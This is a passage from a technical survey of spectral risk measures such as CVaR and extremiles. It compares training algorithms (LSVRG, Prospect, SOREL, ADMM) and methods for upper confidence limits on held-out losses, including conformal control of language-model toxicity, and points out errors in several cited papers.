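
Holland and Haress handle other spectra with a method that uses no gradients of the loss. Each step goes as follows:

1. Draw M fresh examples and estimate the loss distribution F̂ from them.
2. Shift the parameters by a small distance γ in a random direction U.
3. Compute the loss ℓ of one more example at the shifted parameters, and weight it as ℓ · s(F̂(ℓ)).
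4. Move the original parameters against U, in proportion to the weighted loss times d/γ, where d is the number of parameters.

Directions that raise the risk produce larger weighted losses, so on average the parameters move in a direction that lowers a slightly smoothed version of the risk. The printed algorithm estimates F̂ at the original parameters, but step 3 needs it at the shifted ones. Evaluating the M losses at the shifted parameters fixes this and requires no extra computation.

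The blurring causes an error proportional to γ. With n examples in total, the method uses about √n per step for about √n steps, so the error from estimating the gradient is about n^(−1/4)/γ. The sum of the two errors is smallest when γ is about n^(−1/8), and the excess risk then also shrinks like n^(−1/8). Reaching an excess risk of ε therefore takes on the order of ε^(−8) examples, so halving ε takes 256 times as many. A comparable method for the average loss takes on the order of ε^(−6).

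In return, the theorem allows unbounded losses with only a finite second moment. It also requires convex losses, a bounded parameter set and a spectrum with bounded slope, which excludes CVaR. Because the theorem bounds only the average excess risk, Holland and Haress run the method several times and keep the candidate with the lowest robust risk estimate on held-out data. By Markov's inequality, a run's excess risk is more than e times the average with probability at most 1/e, so seven runs are enough for 99.9% confidence that at least one run stays within that limit. Their printed formula gives only three runs, which is too few for this argument.

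Their faster variant does use gradients. It fits a folded normal distribution to the M losses and weights each gradient by s(F̂(ℓ)) + ℓ s′(F̂(ℓ)) f̂(ℓ), where f̂ is the fitted density. The second term should not be there, because it accounts for the loss moving along a fixed distribution, but the distribution also moves with the parameters, and the two effects cancel. The error makes the weights more equal. For the extremile of order 2 and exponentially distributed losses with mean 1, an example with loss 1 should get 64% of the weight of an example with loss 5, but it gets 97%.

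In Holland and Haress's experiments with the exponential spectrum at ρ = 1, the derivative-free method was slow and sensitive to the step size. The faster variant did much better, but ordinary training on the average loss sometimes reached a lower spectral risk, most clearly on the image dataset CIFAR-10. They attribute that gap to untuned step sizes, and the extra term may also contribute.

Two recent methods come from simulation research. Cao and colleagues point out that training on the plug-in estimate requires batches that grow over time, because a fixed batch size leaves a bias that does not shrink. Their simulation method, described in the section on estimation, does not need growing batches and can also train a model. If the risk is strongly convex in the parameters, the root-mean-square error of the parameters falls at a rate close to k^(−1/4) after k iterations. The method estimates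 the slope separately for each parameter, which is impractical for a model with thousands of parameters. *Stochastic Approximation Methods for Distortion Risk Measure Optimization* (2025) replaces the integral over quantile levels with a grid and gives a rate of k^(−4/7), also without batches. This rate does not depend on the number of grid points, so a finer grid reduces the integration error without slowing convergence in k.

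### LSVRG: sorting once per epoch

With a fixed training set, the learner can return to the same examples and reuse old rankings. LSVRG, the method that Mehta and colleagues propose, adapts the stochastic variance-reduced gradient method to sorted losses:

1. Compute all n losses, sort them and fix each example's weight λᵢ according to its rank.
2. Save a copy w̄ of the parameters and the full weighted gradient ḡ at w̄.
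3. For the next N steps, pick a random example i and step along nλᵢ[∇ℓᵢ(w) − ∇ℓᵢ(w̄)] + ḡ, plus the gradient of the regulariser.
4. Return to step 1.

With the weights fixed, the objective is an ordinary weighted average, and the direction in step 3 equals its gradient on average. Subtracting the same example's gradient at w̄ removes most of the noise when w is near w̄, so the step size need not shrink. Each step computes two gradients, and each epoch also computes n gradients and sorts the losses. In practice, N = n works as a default on small datasets.

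The weights become outdated between sorts, and when two losses are nearly equal, a small change in w can swap their weights. The convergence theorem avoids this problem by smoothing, which subtracts a penalty of ν/2 times the sum of the squared differences between the weights and 1/n. The worst-case weights then change gradually with the losses. In the two-output example, smoothing replaces the kink with a parabola for w between −ν/4 and ν/4.

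The theorem applies to convex losses with slopes of at most G and gradients that change at a rate of at most L. It also requires ν to be at least 4nG²/μ, which is very strong smoothing. Under these conditions, the expected distance to the smoothed minimiser halves every 4(n + 8κ) steps, where κ = nσₙL/μ + 1. This is linear convergence, in which the error falls by a constant factor per epoch.

Mehta and colleagues bound the smoothing error on the original objective by νχ²/n, where χ² is the integral of (s(t) − 1)². χ² is 1 for CVaR at level 0.5, 1/3 for the extremile of order 2 and 0.08 for the exponential spectrum with ρ = 1. With the smallest ν that the theorem allows, it cannot guarantee an excess below 4G²χ²/μ on the original objective. By strong convexity, the untrained model w = 0 has an excess of at most G²/(2μ). This is smaller than 4G²χ²/μ for the CVaR and the extremile, so the theorem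 gives no useful guarantee on the original objective for those two spectra.

Smoothing this strong also nearly removes the spectrum's effect on the objective. In logistic regression with CVaR at level 0.5, the smoothed weight of example i near the solution is (1/n)(1 + μ(ℓᵢ − ℓ̄)/(4G²)), where ℓ̄ is the mean loss. With G = 1 and μ = 1/1,000, an example whose loss is 4 above the mean gets 0.1% more weight than an average one, whereas CVaR would double its weight. So the theorem guarantees fast convergence to almost the same model as ordinary training. LSVRG's good experimental results come from the version without smoothing, which the theorem doesn't cover.

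### Prospect: updating the weights at every step

Mehta, Roulet and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Bias and Variance Reduction*, introduced Prospect, which keeps tables of every example's latest loss, gradient and weight. At each step, it

1. picks a random example i and steps along its current weighted gradient, minus the old weighted gradient from the table, plus the sum of all the old weighted gradients;
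2. replaces one entry in the table of losses;
3. recomputes the worst-case weights for the whole table of losses;
4. replaces example i's entries in the tables of gradients and weights.

As w converges, the table entries approach the true values, so both the bias and the noise vanish. Step 3 takes on the order of n operations if the losses are already sorted. The table of gradients usually needs a lot of memory, but for a linear model with one output each gradient is a multiple of the input, so storing one number per example is enough.

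Prospect also smooths the risk, using a penalty whose strength ν is called the shift cost. For convex losses with bounded slopes and smooth gradients, and a regulariser (μ/2)‖w‖², it converges linearly for every positive ν if the step size is small enough. If the penalty is based on the χ² divergence and ν is at least of order G²/(nμ), the squared distance to the solution falls by a factor of e every 2 max(n, 24nσₙ(2 + L/μ)) steps. LSVRG requires a ν larger by a factor of order n. With n = 10,000, L = 1 and μ = 1/n, each such reduction takes Prospect 96 passes over the data for CVaR at level 0.5 and 480 at level 0.9. A high peak weight therefore slows training as well as making the risk harder to estimate.

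The result extends to the original objective if the losses at its minimiser are all different. The smoothed objective then has the same minimiser for any ν below some positive threshold, because where the losses are far enough apart, the worst-case weights are the sorted σ's despite the penalty, and the smoothing only subtracts a constant. The threshold depends on the gaps between the losses at the solution, which the learner doesn't know in advance. The requirement that the losses be different fails in the two-output example, where both are 1 at the minimum.

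### SOREL: limiting how fast the weights change

Ge and Jiang (2025), in *SOREL*, target the original objective directly. They start from its form as a maximum over reweightings and alternate between the weights and the parameters. One round consists of:

1. Compute all n losses, and add a momentum term based on their change since the last round.
2. Add a multiple η of these values to the current weights, then take the nearest allowed weighting.
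3. Hold the weights fixed and run variance-reduced steps on the weighted loss, with a penalty for moving far from the current parameters.

The two-output example shows what step 2 does. If the learner starts at w = 0.5 and re-sorts fully each round, the second example has the larger loss at first and gets all the weight, and minimising its loss gives w = −1. The first example then has the larger loss, so the next round gives w = 1, and w alternates between −1 and 1 forever. If the weights instead move by η = 0.1 times the losses, w goes to −1, −0.6, −0.36 and on towards 0, while the weights approach one half each. This calculation leaves out the momentum and the penalty on w. Unlike smoothing, the limit on movement does not change the solution, because it has no effect once the weights stop moving.

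For convex losses with bounded slopes and smooth gradients, plus a strongly convex regulariser, the expected squared distance to the true minimiser after K rounds is of order nG²/(μ²K²). Reaching a squared distance of ε therefore takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/√ε, which matches a known lower bound for deterministic methods up to logarithms. The number of rounds also grows in proportion to √n·G/μ, which can be large. With n = 10,000, G = 1 and μ = 1/n, getting within distance 1 would take about a million rounds by this formula, ignoring the constant, though far fewer are enough in experiments.

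Ge and Jiang describe SOREL as the first stochastic algorithm with convergence guarantees for spectral risk minimisation. This is true only in a narrow sense:

- LSVRG and Prospect had guarantees for the smoothed objective, and Prospect also had one for the original if the losses at the solution differ.
- Holland and Haress had a guarantee for the original risk on fresh data, though a very slow one and only for spectra with bounded slope.
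- General methods for min-max problems already applied, at the slower rate of 1/ε, as Ge and Jiang acknowledge.
- Drago, a 2024 method by some of the same researchers as Prospect, can also be adapted to the original objective, which Ge and Jiang learned after submitting their paper.

SOREL's contribution is a nearly optimal rate in ε on a fixed training set, for every spectrum including CVaR, with no condition on ties. LSVRG or Prospect could be made accurate on the original objective by choosing ν proportional to ε, but they would then have to process on the order of 1/ε or even 1/ε³ examples and take tiny steps.

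### ADMM for losses that depend on a margin

Xiao, Ge and colleagues, in *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Loss Minimization*, use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a hard problem into easier ones. For a linear classifier with labels of +1 and −1, each example's loss is an increasing function of one number, z = −y(w·x). The method treats the z's as separate variables and repeatedly chooses the best z's given w, fits w to the z's, and adjusts multipliers that push each z towards −y(w·x).

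The first update contains all the sorting and reduces to fitting a non-decreasing sequence. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm does this by merging neighbouring values that are out of order, and Xiao and colleagues speed it up by merging several at once. The second update is a least-squares problem if the regulariser is a multiple of ‖w‖², and no learning rate is needed.

The method takes on the order of 1/ε² iterations to reach a point that satisfies the optimality conditions to within ε. With non-decreasing weights and a convex regulariser, such points approximate the global minimum. The method also works with weights that decrease for the largest losses, as in trimming, but then it may stop at a point that is not a global minimum. For regularisers with kinks, the proof assumes that the changes in the multipliers have a finite sum of squares, which cannot be checked beforehand. A smoothed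 variant avoids this assumption but needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ iterations.

The loss must be monotone in z, which rules out squared error in regression. Every iteration also processes the whole sample, so Xiao and colleagues expect the algorithm to slow down on large datasets.

### Speed in experiments

Mehta and colleagues compared LSVRG with minibatch stochastic gradient descent (SGD, batch size 64) on four small regression problems. They used CVaR at level 0.5, the extremile of order 2 and the exponential spectrum with ρ = 1. Without smoothing, LSVRG converged linearly for the mean and the two smooth spectra, and was often much faster than SGD. For CVaR it was no faster than SGD.

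They also tracked how often the order of the losses changed between epochs on a simulated dataset of 800 examples. The order soon settled under the smooth spectra but was still changing after 64 epochs under CVaR. The jump in CVaR's spectrum plausibly explains this. When the 400th and 401st losses swap places, their weights switch between 0 and 0.0025 under CVaR but change by only about 0.000003 under the extremile of order 2.

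Prospect's experiments used a shift cost of 1, so they measured progress on a smoothed objective. On the concrete dataset (824 examples) with CVaR, and on the power dataset (7,654 examples) with the extremile, Prospect reduced the gap to the optimum to 10^(−8) of its starting value in half as many passes through the data as LSVRG. SGD did not converge at any learning rate. On text and image datasets of 10,000 and 20,000 examples, LSVRG fell behind, which Mehta and colleagues attribute to weights that go stale over long epochs.

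Ge and Jiang ran LSVRG and Prospect without smoothing and found that both algorithms often missed the true optimum. On the power dataset, Prospect needed fewer passes than SOREL but took much more time, because it recomputes n weights at every step. The next table gives the excess risk remaining on two larger tasks, as a share of the initial excess. The census task is to predict whether an adult is employed, and the law school task is to predict students' grades. A negative value means that SOREL reached a lower risk than the reference solution.

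| Task and spectrum | SGD | LSVRG | Prospect | SOREL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, CVaR | 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Census, exponential | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ | −2.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Census, extremile | 5.1 × 10⁻³ | 7.9 × 10⁻³ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Law school, CVaR | 3.8 × 10⁻³ | 5.9 × 10⁻³ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Law school, exponential | 7.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | −1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
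| Law school, extremile | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁶ | −2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

SOREL is the most accurate in every row, and LSVRG is worse than plain SGD in four of the six rows. CVaR is the hardest spectrum for every method on the law school data, but the extremile is the hardest on the census data. So CVaR's slow convergence on the small regression problems does not hold in general.

Although SGD is biased, its remaining excess is below 1% of the initial excess throughout. A trained model's excess risk includes the optimisation error plus twice the uniform estimation error. With a few thousand examples, the estimation error can easily exceed SGD's remaining excess, and then SOREL's extra accuracy will rarely matter on new data.

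Xiao and colleagues compare ADMM's running time with those of SGD and LSVRG only for the average loss, on synthetic data with up to 10,000 examples, where ADMM was much faster. On a trimmed objective, which averages only the losses between two ranks, ADMM was faster on all five real datasets than a method that splits the objective into a difference of convex functions. For CVaR they report final objective values. With logistic loss and a squared-norm penalty, all the methods reached practically equal values on both datasets. With hinge loss and a penalty on the absolute values of the parameters, ADMM and one version of LSVRG reached 0.679 on the SVMguide dataset, while SGD reached 0.857 and the other version of LSVRG 0.912. ADMM's advantage is thus mainly that it is reliable on objectives with many kinks.

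### Which method to use

For a linear model with up to a few thousand examples, sorting all the losses at every step is fast enough. L-BFGS, which estimates curvature from past gradients, is a good first choice, and Ge and Jiang used it for their reference solutions. ADMM is a better fit for classification with the hinge loss or an L1 penalty.

With tens or hundreds of thousands of examples and a linear model, SOREL is the best choice on current evidence, especially for CVaR. Prospect has one learning rate to tune and is competitive when n is small enough for its bookkeeping. LSVRG is simpler, but at this size it needs frequent sorting. On a wildlife-image dataset of 20,000 examples, Mehta and colleagues had to shorten its epoch to 100 steps, which meant a full pass over the data every 100 steps.

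The linear convergence rates do not apply to deep networks, whose losses are not convex in the parameters. One workaround is to train the network on the average loss, freeze all but the last layer, and fit that layer with a spectral risk, which is a convex problem. Mehta and colleagues did this for images and short texts. Training was unstable on text features from a network they had not adapted to the task. After two epochs of ordinary fine-tuning on half of the data, training became stable, and LSVRG could run for 1,000 steps between sorts.

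Every layer of a network can be trained on a spectral risk, but the evidence for this is limited. Liu and colleagues trained an image classifier, VGG-16, on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs under several risks, and each objective generally fell during training. Their method sorts all the losses at every step, and they leave minibatches to future work. It is also unclear how strongly one of the risks, CVaR at 0.05, emphasised large losses. They describe it as the mean of the worst 5% of losses, but in their table for other models, the figures with this label equal the mean loss divided by 0.95, which is what the worst 95% would give if the smallest losses are near zero.

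For a large network, minibatches are the only practical option, and the spectrum can be chosen with their bias in mind. Extremiles of integer order have unbiased batch weights, and CVaR can avoid the bias through its threshold form. For the exponential spectrum, a milder spectrum or a larger batch reduces the bias, so the learner can use the largest batch that fits in memory. With any method, computing the plug-in risk on the whole training set every few epochs takes one pass without gradients and shows whether the batch objective is diverging from the intended one.

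## Confidence bounds on held-out data

Someone who has to approve a finished model may want a number that its spectral risk R probably doesn't exceed. A 95% upper confidence limit is a number U, computed from the losses on a held-out sample, such that U ≥ R for at least 95% of such samples.

The plug-in estimate R̂ can't serve as the upper bound U because it is below the true risk in about half of large samples and in more than half of small ones. With 50 exponentially distributed losses and CVaR at level 0.99, for example, it is too low in 83% of samples.

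Each method below adds a margin to the estimate, and an example shows how much the margins differ. Suppose losses can't exceed 1, and a model's loss is close to 1 on 50 of 1,000 held-out examples and close to 0 on the other 950. The worst tenth of the sample is 100 examples, half of them with a loss close to 1, so the plug-in CVaR at level 0.9 is about 0.5.

### A band around the distribution function

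The simplest valid margin comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. With n = 1,000 and 95% confidence, the true distribution function F is within ε = 0.043 of the empirical one, F̂, at every loss value at once. For losses between 0 and 1, the margin is ε times the peak weight. CVaR at level 0.9 has a peak weight of 10, so the margin is 0.43 and the limit in the example is 0.93, only slightly below 1, the largest possible loss.

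Two changes sharpen this limit. An upper limit only has to allow for F being below F̂, and the one-sided inequality gives ε = √(log(1/δ)/(2n)), or 0.0387, where δ = 0.05 is the allowed probability of failure. The learner can also find the worst distribution inside the band instead of multiplying ε by the peak weight. This distribution takes a share ε of the probability away from the smallest losses and moves it to the largest possible loss, B. If F is inside the band, every quantile of the shifted distribution is at least as high as the true one, so every spectral risk is too. For CVaR with ε below 1 − q, the limit is

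U = 1/(1 − q) × [∫ Qₙ(t) dt + εB], with t running from q + ε to 1,

where Qₙ is the sample quantile function. Compared with the plug-in estimate, the smallest losses in the tail, a share ε of the sample, give way to B. The margin is therefore ε/(1 − q) times the difference between B and the average of the replaced losses. It is only 0.03 if the losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the example the replaced losses are close to 0, so the margin is the full 0.387 and U is 0.89.

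Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, derived CVaR bounds of this kind as reweighted sums of order statistics. In their experiments, the upper bound was usually lower than Brown's earlier bound, though it can be higher. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) restates the same bounds as the CVaR of a shifted distribution, which is easier to interpret.

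One confidence band covers all spectra at once, just as the uniform bounds cover many models. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns et al., 2025) uses such a band to bound means, quantiles and CVaR from a single set of simulations without splitting δ among them.

At high levels the band is loose because its margin can grow in proportion to the peak weight. For losses between 0 and 1, *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) proves a CVaR bound whose margin grows roughly with the square root of the peak weight. The margin depends on the unknown true CVaR, so the learner solves for the largest CVaR consistent with the estimate. With 100,000 losses, 500 of them close to 1 and the rest close to 0, the plug-in CVaR at level 0.99 is 0.5. This bound gives an upper limit of 0.60, and the band gives 0.89.

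### Bands that are tighter in the tail

The DKW band has the same width everywhere, but F̂ is much more accurate in the tail than in the middle. For a continuous F, the value of F at the i-th smallest loss has the same distribution as the i-th smallest of n independent uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. With n = 1,000, its standard deviation is 0.016 at rank 500 and 0.003 at rank 990. The DKW margin of 0.0387 is 2.4 standard deviations at rank 500 and 12 at rank 990.

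Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, replace it with a band whose width varies:

1. Give each rank i a score for how low F(ℓ₍ᵢ₎) is. The Berk–Jones score is the probability that the i-th smallest of n uniform numbers would be lower still.
2. Compute the critical value that the smallest of the n scores exceeds with probability 1 − δ. It depends only on n and δ.
3. Convert the critical value into lower limits bᵢ, so that F(ℓ₍ᵢ₎) ≥ bᵢ for all i at once with probability at least 1 − δ.
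4. Draw the staircase that equals bᵢ from ℓ₍ᵢ₎ up to the next loss and reaches 1 at B, and compute its spectral risk.

The guarantee holds for every n and every loss distribution with a known maximum, if the losses are independent draws. With 1,000 losses, the Berk–Jones band allows at most 0.0099 of the probability to lie above the largest observed loss, compared with 0.0387 for DKW. In the example, the Berk–Jones band gives a limit of at most 0.82. A truncated version leaves out the low ranks, which CVaR ignores, so it can allocate more of δ to the tail.

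Snell and colleagues tested these bands on MS-COCO, a dataset of photographs that can each show several of 80 kinds of object. A neural network scored every kind, and the prediction was the set of kinds that scored above a threshold. The loss was 1 minus the average of sensitivity and specificity. For each of 1,000 random splits of the data, they used 500 validation images to choose the threshold with the lowest limit from 500 candidates.

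For CVaR at level 0.9, the truncated Berk–Jones limit averaged 0.419 and the full version 0.453, while the CVaR on test images was about 0.21. A constant-width band gave 0.971 because correcting for 500 candidates means using δ/500 for each, which widens the band's margin to about 0.096. The upper bound B on the loss then replaces nearly all of the worst tenth of the losses.

These limits are safe but very loose. The test CVaR did not exceed the limit in any of the 1,000 splits, although the method allows it to do so in 5% of them. One reason is that the correction does not account for neighbouring thresholds producing almost the same predictions.

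### A normal limit for language model outputs

For large samples, the learner can instead treat the plug-in estimate as approximately normal. The limit is R̂ + z σ̂/√n, where σ̂ estimates the large-sample standard deviation and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. In the example σ̂ is 2.18, so the limit is 0.61.

Chen and colleagues use this limit in conformal distortion risk control. Conformal methods use held-out examples to set a threshold on a model's output, without assumptions about how the model works. Here the model is a language model, the loss is how toxic people find its response, and a cheap automatic score stands in for their ratings after deployment:

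1. For each of n prompts, sample a set of candidate responses and collect human ratings for all of them.
2. For each threshold λ, keep the candidates whose automatic score is below λ. The loss is the worst human rating among them, or 0 if none remain.
3. Compute the upper limit on the risk at each λ.
4. Choose the largest λ for which this limit, and the limit at every smaller λ, is at most a target α.

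After deployment, the system samples responses until one scores below λ. The learner doesn't have to divide δ among the thresholds, because the risk never decreases as λ increases. If the chosen λ is too high, the upper confidence bound must have been too low at the value of λ where the true risk equals α, which happens with probability about δ.

Chen and colleagues promise finite-sample guarantees in their introduction, but their theorem is asymptotic in n. It also assumes that losses are bounded and have a continuous distribution. If a system declines some prompts, the distribution is not continuous, because each of those prompts has a loss of exactly 0. This is not a problem for CVaR as long as the quantile function is continuous at q.

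More seriously, their algorithm computes σ̂ from the double sum without gaps described in the section on estimation. The correct double sum multiplies the term for ranks i and j by (ℓ₍ᵢ₊₁₎ − ℓ₍ᵢ₎)(ℓ₍ⱼ₊₁₎ − ℓ₍ⱼ₎) instead of 1/n². For CVaR at level 0.9 in large samples, the printed sum makes σ̂ about 0.18. The limit in the example would then be 0.51 and would hold in about 55% of samples instead of 95%. An implementation should use their integral formula or, for CVaR, their simpler variance formula.

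Chen and colleagues ran their experiment on 10,000 prompts with the language model Llama 2 7B. Scores from a toxicity classifier, Detoxify, stood in for human ratings, and copies of Detoxify retrained on biased data provided the automatic scores. They set λ on 60% of the prompts and tested on the rest, with targets from 0.15 to 0.35 and CVaR levels of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The normal limit, the DKW band and the Berk–Jones band all kept the average test CVaR below the target. The normal limit came closest to the target and needed the fewest sampled responses, and its advantage was larger at higher CVaR levels.

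These results are weak evidence that the limit holds 95% of the time, because they are averages over 15 random splits (three for Berk–Jones) and don't show how often the risk exceeded its target.

### Counting where new losses can fall

Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, aim for a limit as tight as the normal one that also holds in small samples. They bound a slightly different quantity, the plug-in risk of a batch of m future losses rather than the risk of the whole population.

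Sorted, the n calibration losses divide the range of possible losses into n + 1 bins. If all the losses are independent draws from one distribution without ties, every way of distributing the m future losses over the bins is equally likely. Suppose the calibration losses are 0.2 and 0.5, the maximum is 1 and m = 2. There are six possible sets of counts, each with probability 1/6. The method then works as follows:

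1. For each set of counts, round every future loss up to the top of its bin.
2. Compute the spectral risk of the rounded losses.
3. Take the (1 − δ)-quantile of these risks as the limit.

For two losses, CVaR at level 0.5 is the larger one, so the six risks are 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1. The 50% limit is therefore 0.5. With realistic sizes there are too many sets of counts to list, so Shi and colleagues sample them at random. To control a model, they choose the smallest setting λ whose limit is at most α, assuming that every loss is bounded and never increases as λ rises.

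The guarantee is stated for every n and m, but the proof has a gap. It ranks the possible sets of counts by their rounded-up risk and assumes that the rank of the actual counts is uniform. The counts are uniform before the calibration losses are known, but not once they are, and the ranking depends on those losses. For a single quantile the ranking is always the same, so the proof works. For the mean, it fails with two calibration and two future losses, all uniform between 0 and 1, at 50% confidence. The rounded-up risk is within the limit in only 40% of cases, while the proof needs at least 50%. The actual risk is within the limit in 62.5% of cases, because rounding up overstates it. The theorem may therefore still be true for spectral risks, but this argument doesn't prove it.

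The experiments used 200 calibration and 500 test examples, CVaR at level 0.8, a target of 0.4 and 90% confidence. The loss was the share of true labels, or of tumour pixels, that the prediction missed. The table shows how often the test CVaR stayed within the target over 1,000 trials, with its average distance from the target in brackets.

| Task | Truncated Berk–Jones | Normal limit | Occupancy |
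|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps in medical images | 100% (0.324) | 84.4% | 93.5% (0.120) |
| Objects in MS-COCO photographs | 100% (0.325) | 84.1% | 95.9% (0.082) |
| Emotions in online comments | 100% (0.336) | 84.4% | 92.5% (0.139) |

On MS-COCO, the occupancy method needed 3.3 labels per photograph to reach the target and the Berk–Jones band needed 6.8. The 78.64% reduction in the paper's abstract is for a different measure, the average of the quantiles between 0.85 and 0.95, which isn't a spectral risk.

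The normal limit fell short of the required 90% coverage in all three tasks, mostly because it bounds the population's risk and doesn't allow for the random variation of a 500-example test batch. At these sample sizes, a limit that covered the population's risk exactly 90% of the time would cover the batch's risk only about 86% of the time. Shi and colleagues instead attribute the shortfall to the limit's reliance on large samples.

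Their appendix also copies the sum without gaps from Chen and colleagues, and it mistakenly divides the error by σ̂² where the original theorem divides by σ̂.

Shi and colleagues derive a confidence limit for the whole population by letting m go to infinity. The bin probabilities are then drawn uniformly from all sets of n + 1 probabilities that add up to 1. Their printed formula rounds losses down to the bottom of each bin, so it needs correcting before use. With losses rounded up, the limit in the example is 0.63, which is 10 times the classical exact limit for a failure rate.

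### A guarantee that holds on average

Eom and Ersal (2026), in *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control*, treat a spectral risk as an average of weighted losses, E[L · s(F(L))]. Their application is a vehicle that has to avoid obstacles whose positions it predicts imperfectly. The setting λ is a safety buffer around each predicted position, and the loss is the prediction error minus λ. They estimate F from a small separate sample, give each of n calibration losses the weight wᵢ = s(F̂(ℓᵢ)), and choose the smallest λ for which

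(w₁ℓ₁ + … + wₙℓₙ + ‖s‖∞B)/(w₁ + … + wₙ + ‖s‖∞)

is at most the target. The extra term represents the next, unseen case by assuming the largest loss and the largest weight. If the spectrum is unbounded, they cut it off close to level 1 and lower the target to compensate.

The guarantee is for the risk averaged over calibration sets, so the risk can exceed the target for many individual sets. In the example, the formula gives a limit of about 0.505, which would hold in only about 53% of samples. The theorem also requires the true F, but the paper estimates it from 100 examples. Using 1,000 made no meaningful difference in the paper's simulation. The theorem the paper relies on also assumes that each example's weight stays fixed as λ changes. This is true here because λ lowers every loss equally, but it would fail for a setting that reorders the losses.

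In 1,000 simulated encounters with a moving obstacle, with CVaR at level 0.9, the conformal method always avoided the obstacle, while a controller that estimated the risk by sampling from its own prediction model avoided it 67.5% of the time. The conformal method violated the risk constraint at some point in 6.0% of runs, and the sampling controller did so in 52.9%. The prediction model had a deliberate bias of half a metre in each direction. Only the conformal method had calibration data that revealed this bias, so the comparison mostly measures the value of those data.

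| Method | Limit in the example | Guarantee | Assumptions besides independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in estimate | 0.50 | None | |
| Shifted DKW band | 0.89 | At least 95%, for every n and all spectra at once | Known maximum loss |
| Berk–Jones band | At most 0.82 | At least 95%, for every n and all spectra at once | Known maximum loss |
| Normal limit | 0.61 | Approaches 95% as n grows | Bounded, continuous losses |
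| Occupancy, whole population | 0.63 | 95% here, unproved for spectral risks in general | Known maximum loss |
| Conformal spectral risk control | 0.505 | On average over calibration sets | Known maximum loss, known F |

### How a valid limit fails

**Reuse of the held-out set.** A 95% upper limit is valid for one model chosen before anyone looks at the held-out losses. With 14 models evaluated on 14 separate samples, the probability that at least one limit is too low can be as high as 51%. Releasing the model with the lowest limit tends to select one whose limit is too low. Dividing δ by the number of models corrects for this. For 500 models and 1,000 examples, the correction raises the one-sided DKW margin only from 0.039 to 0.068.

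The correction applies only to a list of models fixed in advance. A team that studies the held-out failures, retrains the model and tests it again on the same examples has no such list, so it needs a fresh sample or a bound over the whole model class. A confidence band remains valid if the spectrum is changed after seeing the losses, but an interval based on the normal limit does not account for this reuse of the data.

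**Distribution shift.** The guarantees of Chen and colleagues and of Shi and colleagues apply only to new cases from the same distribution as the calibration data. If the failure rate in the example doubles from 5% to 10% after deployment, the CVaR at level 0.9 rises from 0.5 to 1, which is above every limit in the table.

A limit on the CVaR at a higher level gives some protection against a change in the population. If the new population reweights the old one so that no kind of case becomes more than c times as common, its CVaR at level q is at most the old population's CVaR at level 1 − (1 − q)/c. For example, if no kind of case more than doubles in frequency, a bound on the original CVaR at level 0.95 also bounds the new CVaR at level 0.9. In the example, the plug-in estimate of the original CVaR at level 0.95 is already 1, so the data give no reassurance.

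Dependence between examples causes a similar failure. A thousand scans from 100 patients can carry little more information than 100 independent scans, and limits computed with n = 1,000 are then too low.

**Unbounded losses.** The bands and the conformal methods all assign some probability to the largest possible loss, so the limit is infinite if losses are unbounded. No method can avoid this without further assumptions, because a sample can easily miss a rare failure with an arbitrarily large loss.

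When a process's total has no known maximum, only averages that include the upper tail lack a finite upper confidence limit. In a simulation by Budde and colleagues with 100 runs of such a process, the mean had a lower limit of 10.08 and no finite upper limit. The mean of the lowest 30% of totals had limits of 4.56 and 10.14.

Assumptions about the tail of the loss distribution can replace a known maximum loss. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) uses the plug-in estimate for light tails and a truncated estimate for heavy tails with a bounded moment. The bounds often contain unknown quantities. For example, the bound for sub-exponential losses in *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) depends on the true mean and quantile. This bound also limits the probability that the estimate is too high, so it gives a lower limit on the risk, not an upper one.

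A known upper bound on the second moment is easier to use. Capping the losses at B lowers a spectral risk by at most ‖s‖∞ × E[L²]/(4B), so the learner can bound the capped risk and add this amount. However, the resulting bound can be loose. With E[L²] = 1, a peak weight of 10 and a cap of 5, the correction is 0.5. With 1,000 losses, the probability mass that the Berk–Jones band allows above the largest observed loss can add another 0.5.

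For a classifier, it is better to change the model so that its loss has a maximum. With ten classes, for example, the learner can mix the predicted probabilities with 1% of a uniform distribution. Every class then has a probability of at least 0.001, so the cross-entropy can't exceed 6.91. Mixing raises the loss on any example by at most about 0.01. The limit applies to the modified model, so that is the model to deploy.

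## What training on spectral risk changes in the model

Training on a spectral risk can produce the same model as training on the average loss, or a model that differs only in how confident its predictions are. This happens when the loss only counts errors, and often when the model is flexible enough to fit every training example.

### When the loss only counts errors

With a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, a classifier with error rate p has a spectral risk of g(p), where g is the distortion function from earlier. Since g never falls as p rises, a classifier with the lowest error rate in the class also has the lowest spectral risk, whatever the spectrum. Error rates of 5%, 12% and 30% give extremiles of order 10 of 0.40, 0.72 and 0.97, in the same order. Under CVaR at level 0.9 they give 0.5, 1 and 1, so the last two classifiers tie.

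A spectral risk does not depend on which people the model gets wrong. Suppose two classifiers each make 100 errors on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom belong to a minority. One misclassifies ten minority patients and 90 others, while the other misclassifies every minority patient and no one else. Their zero-one losses have the same distribution, so all their spectral risks under that loss are equal.

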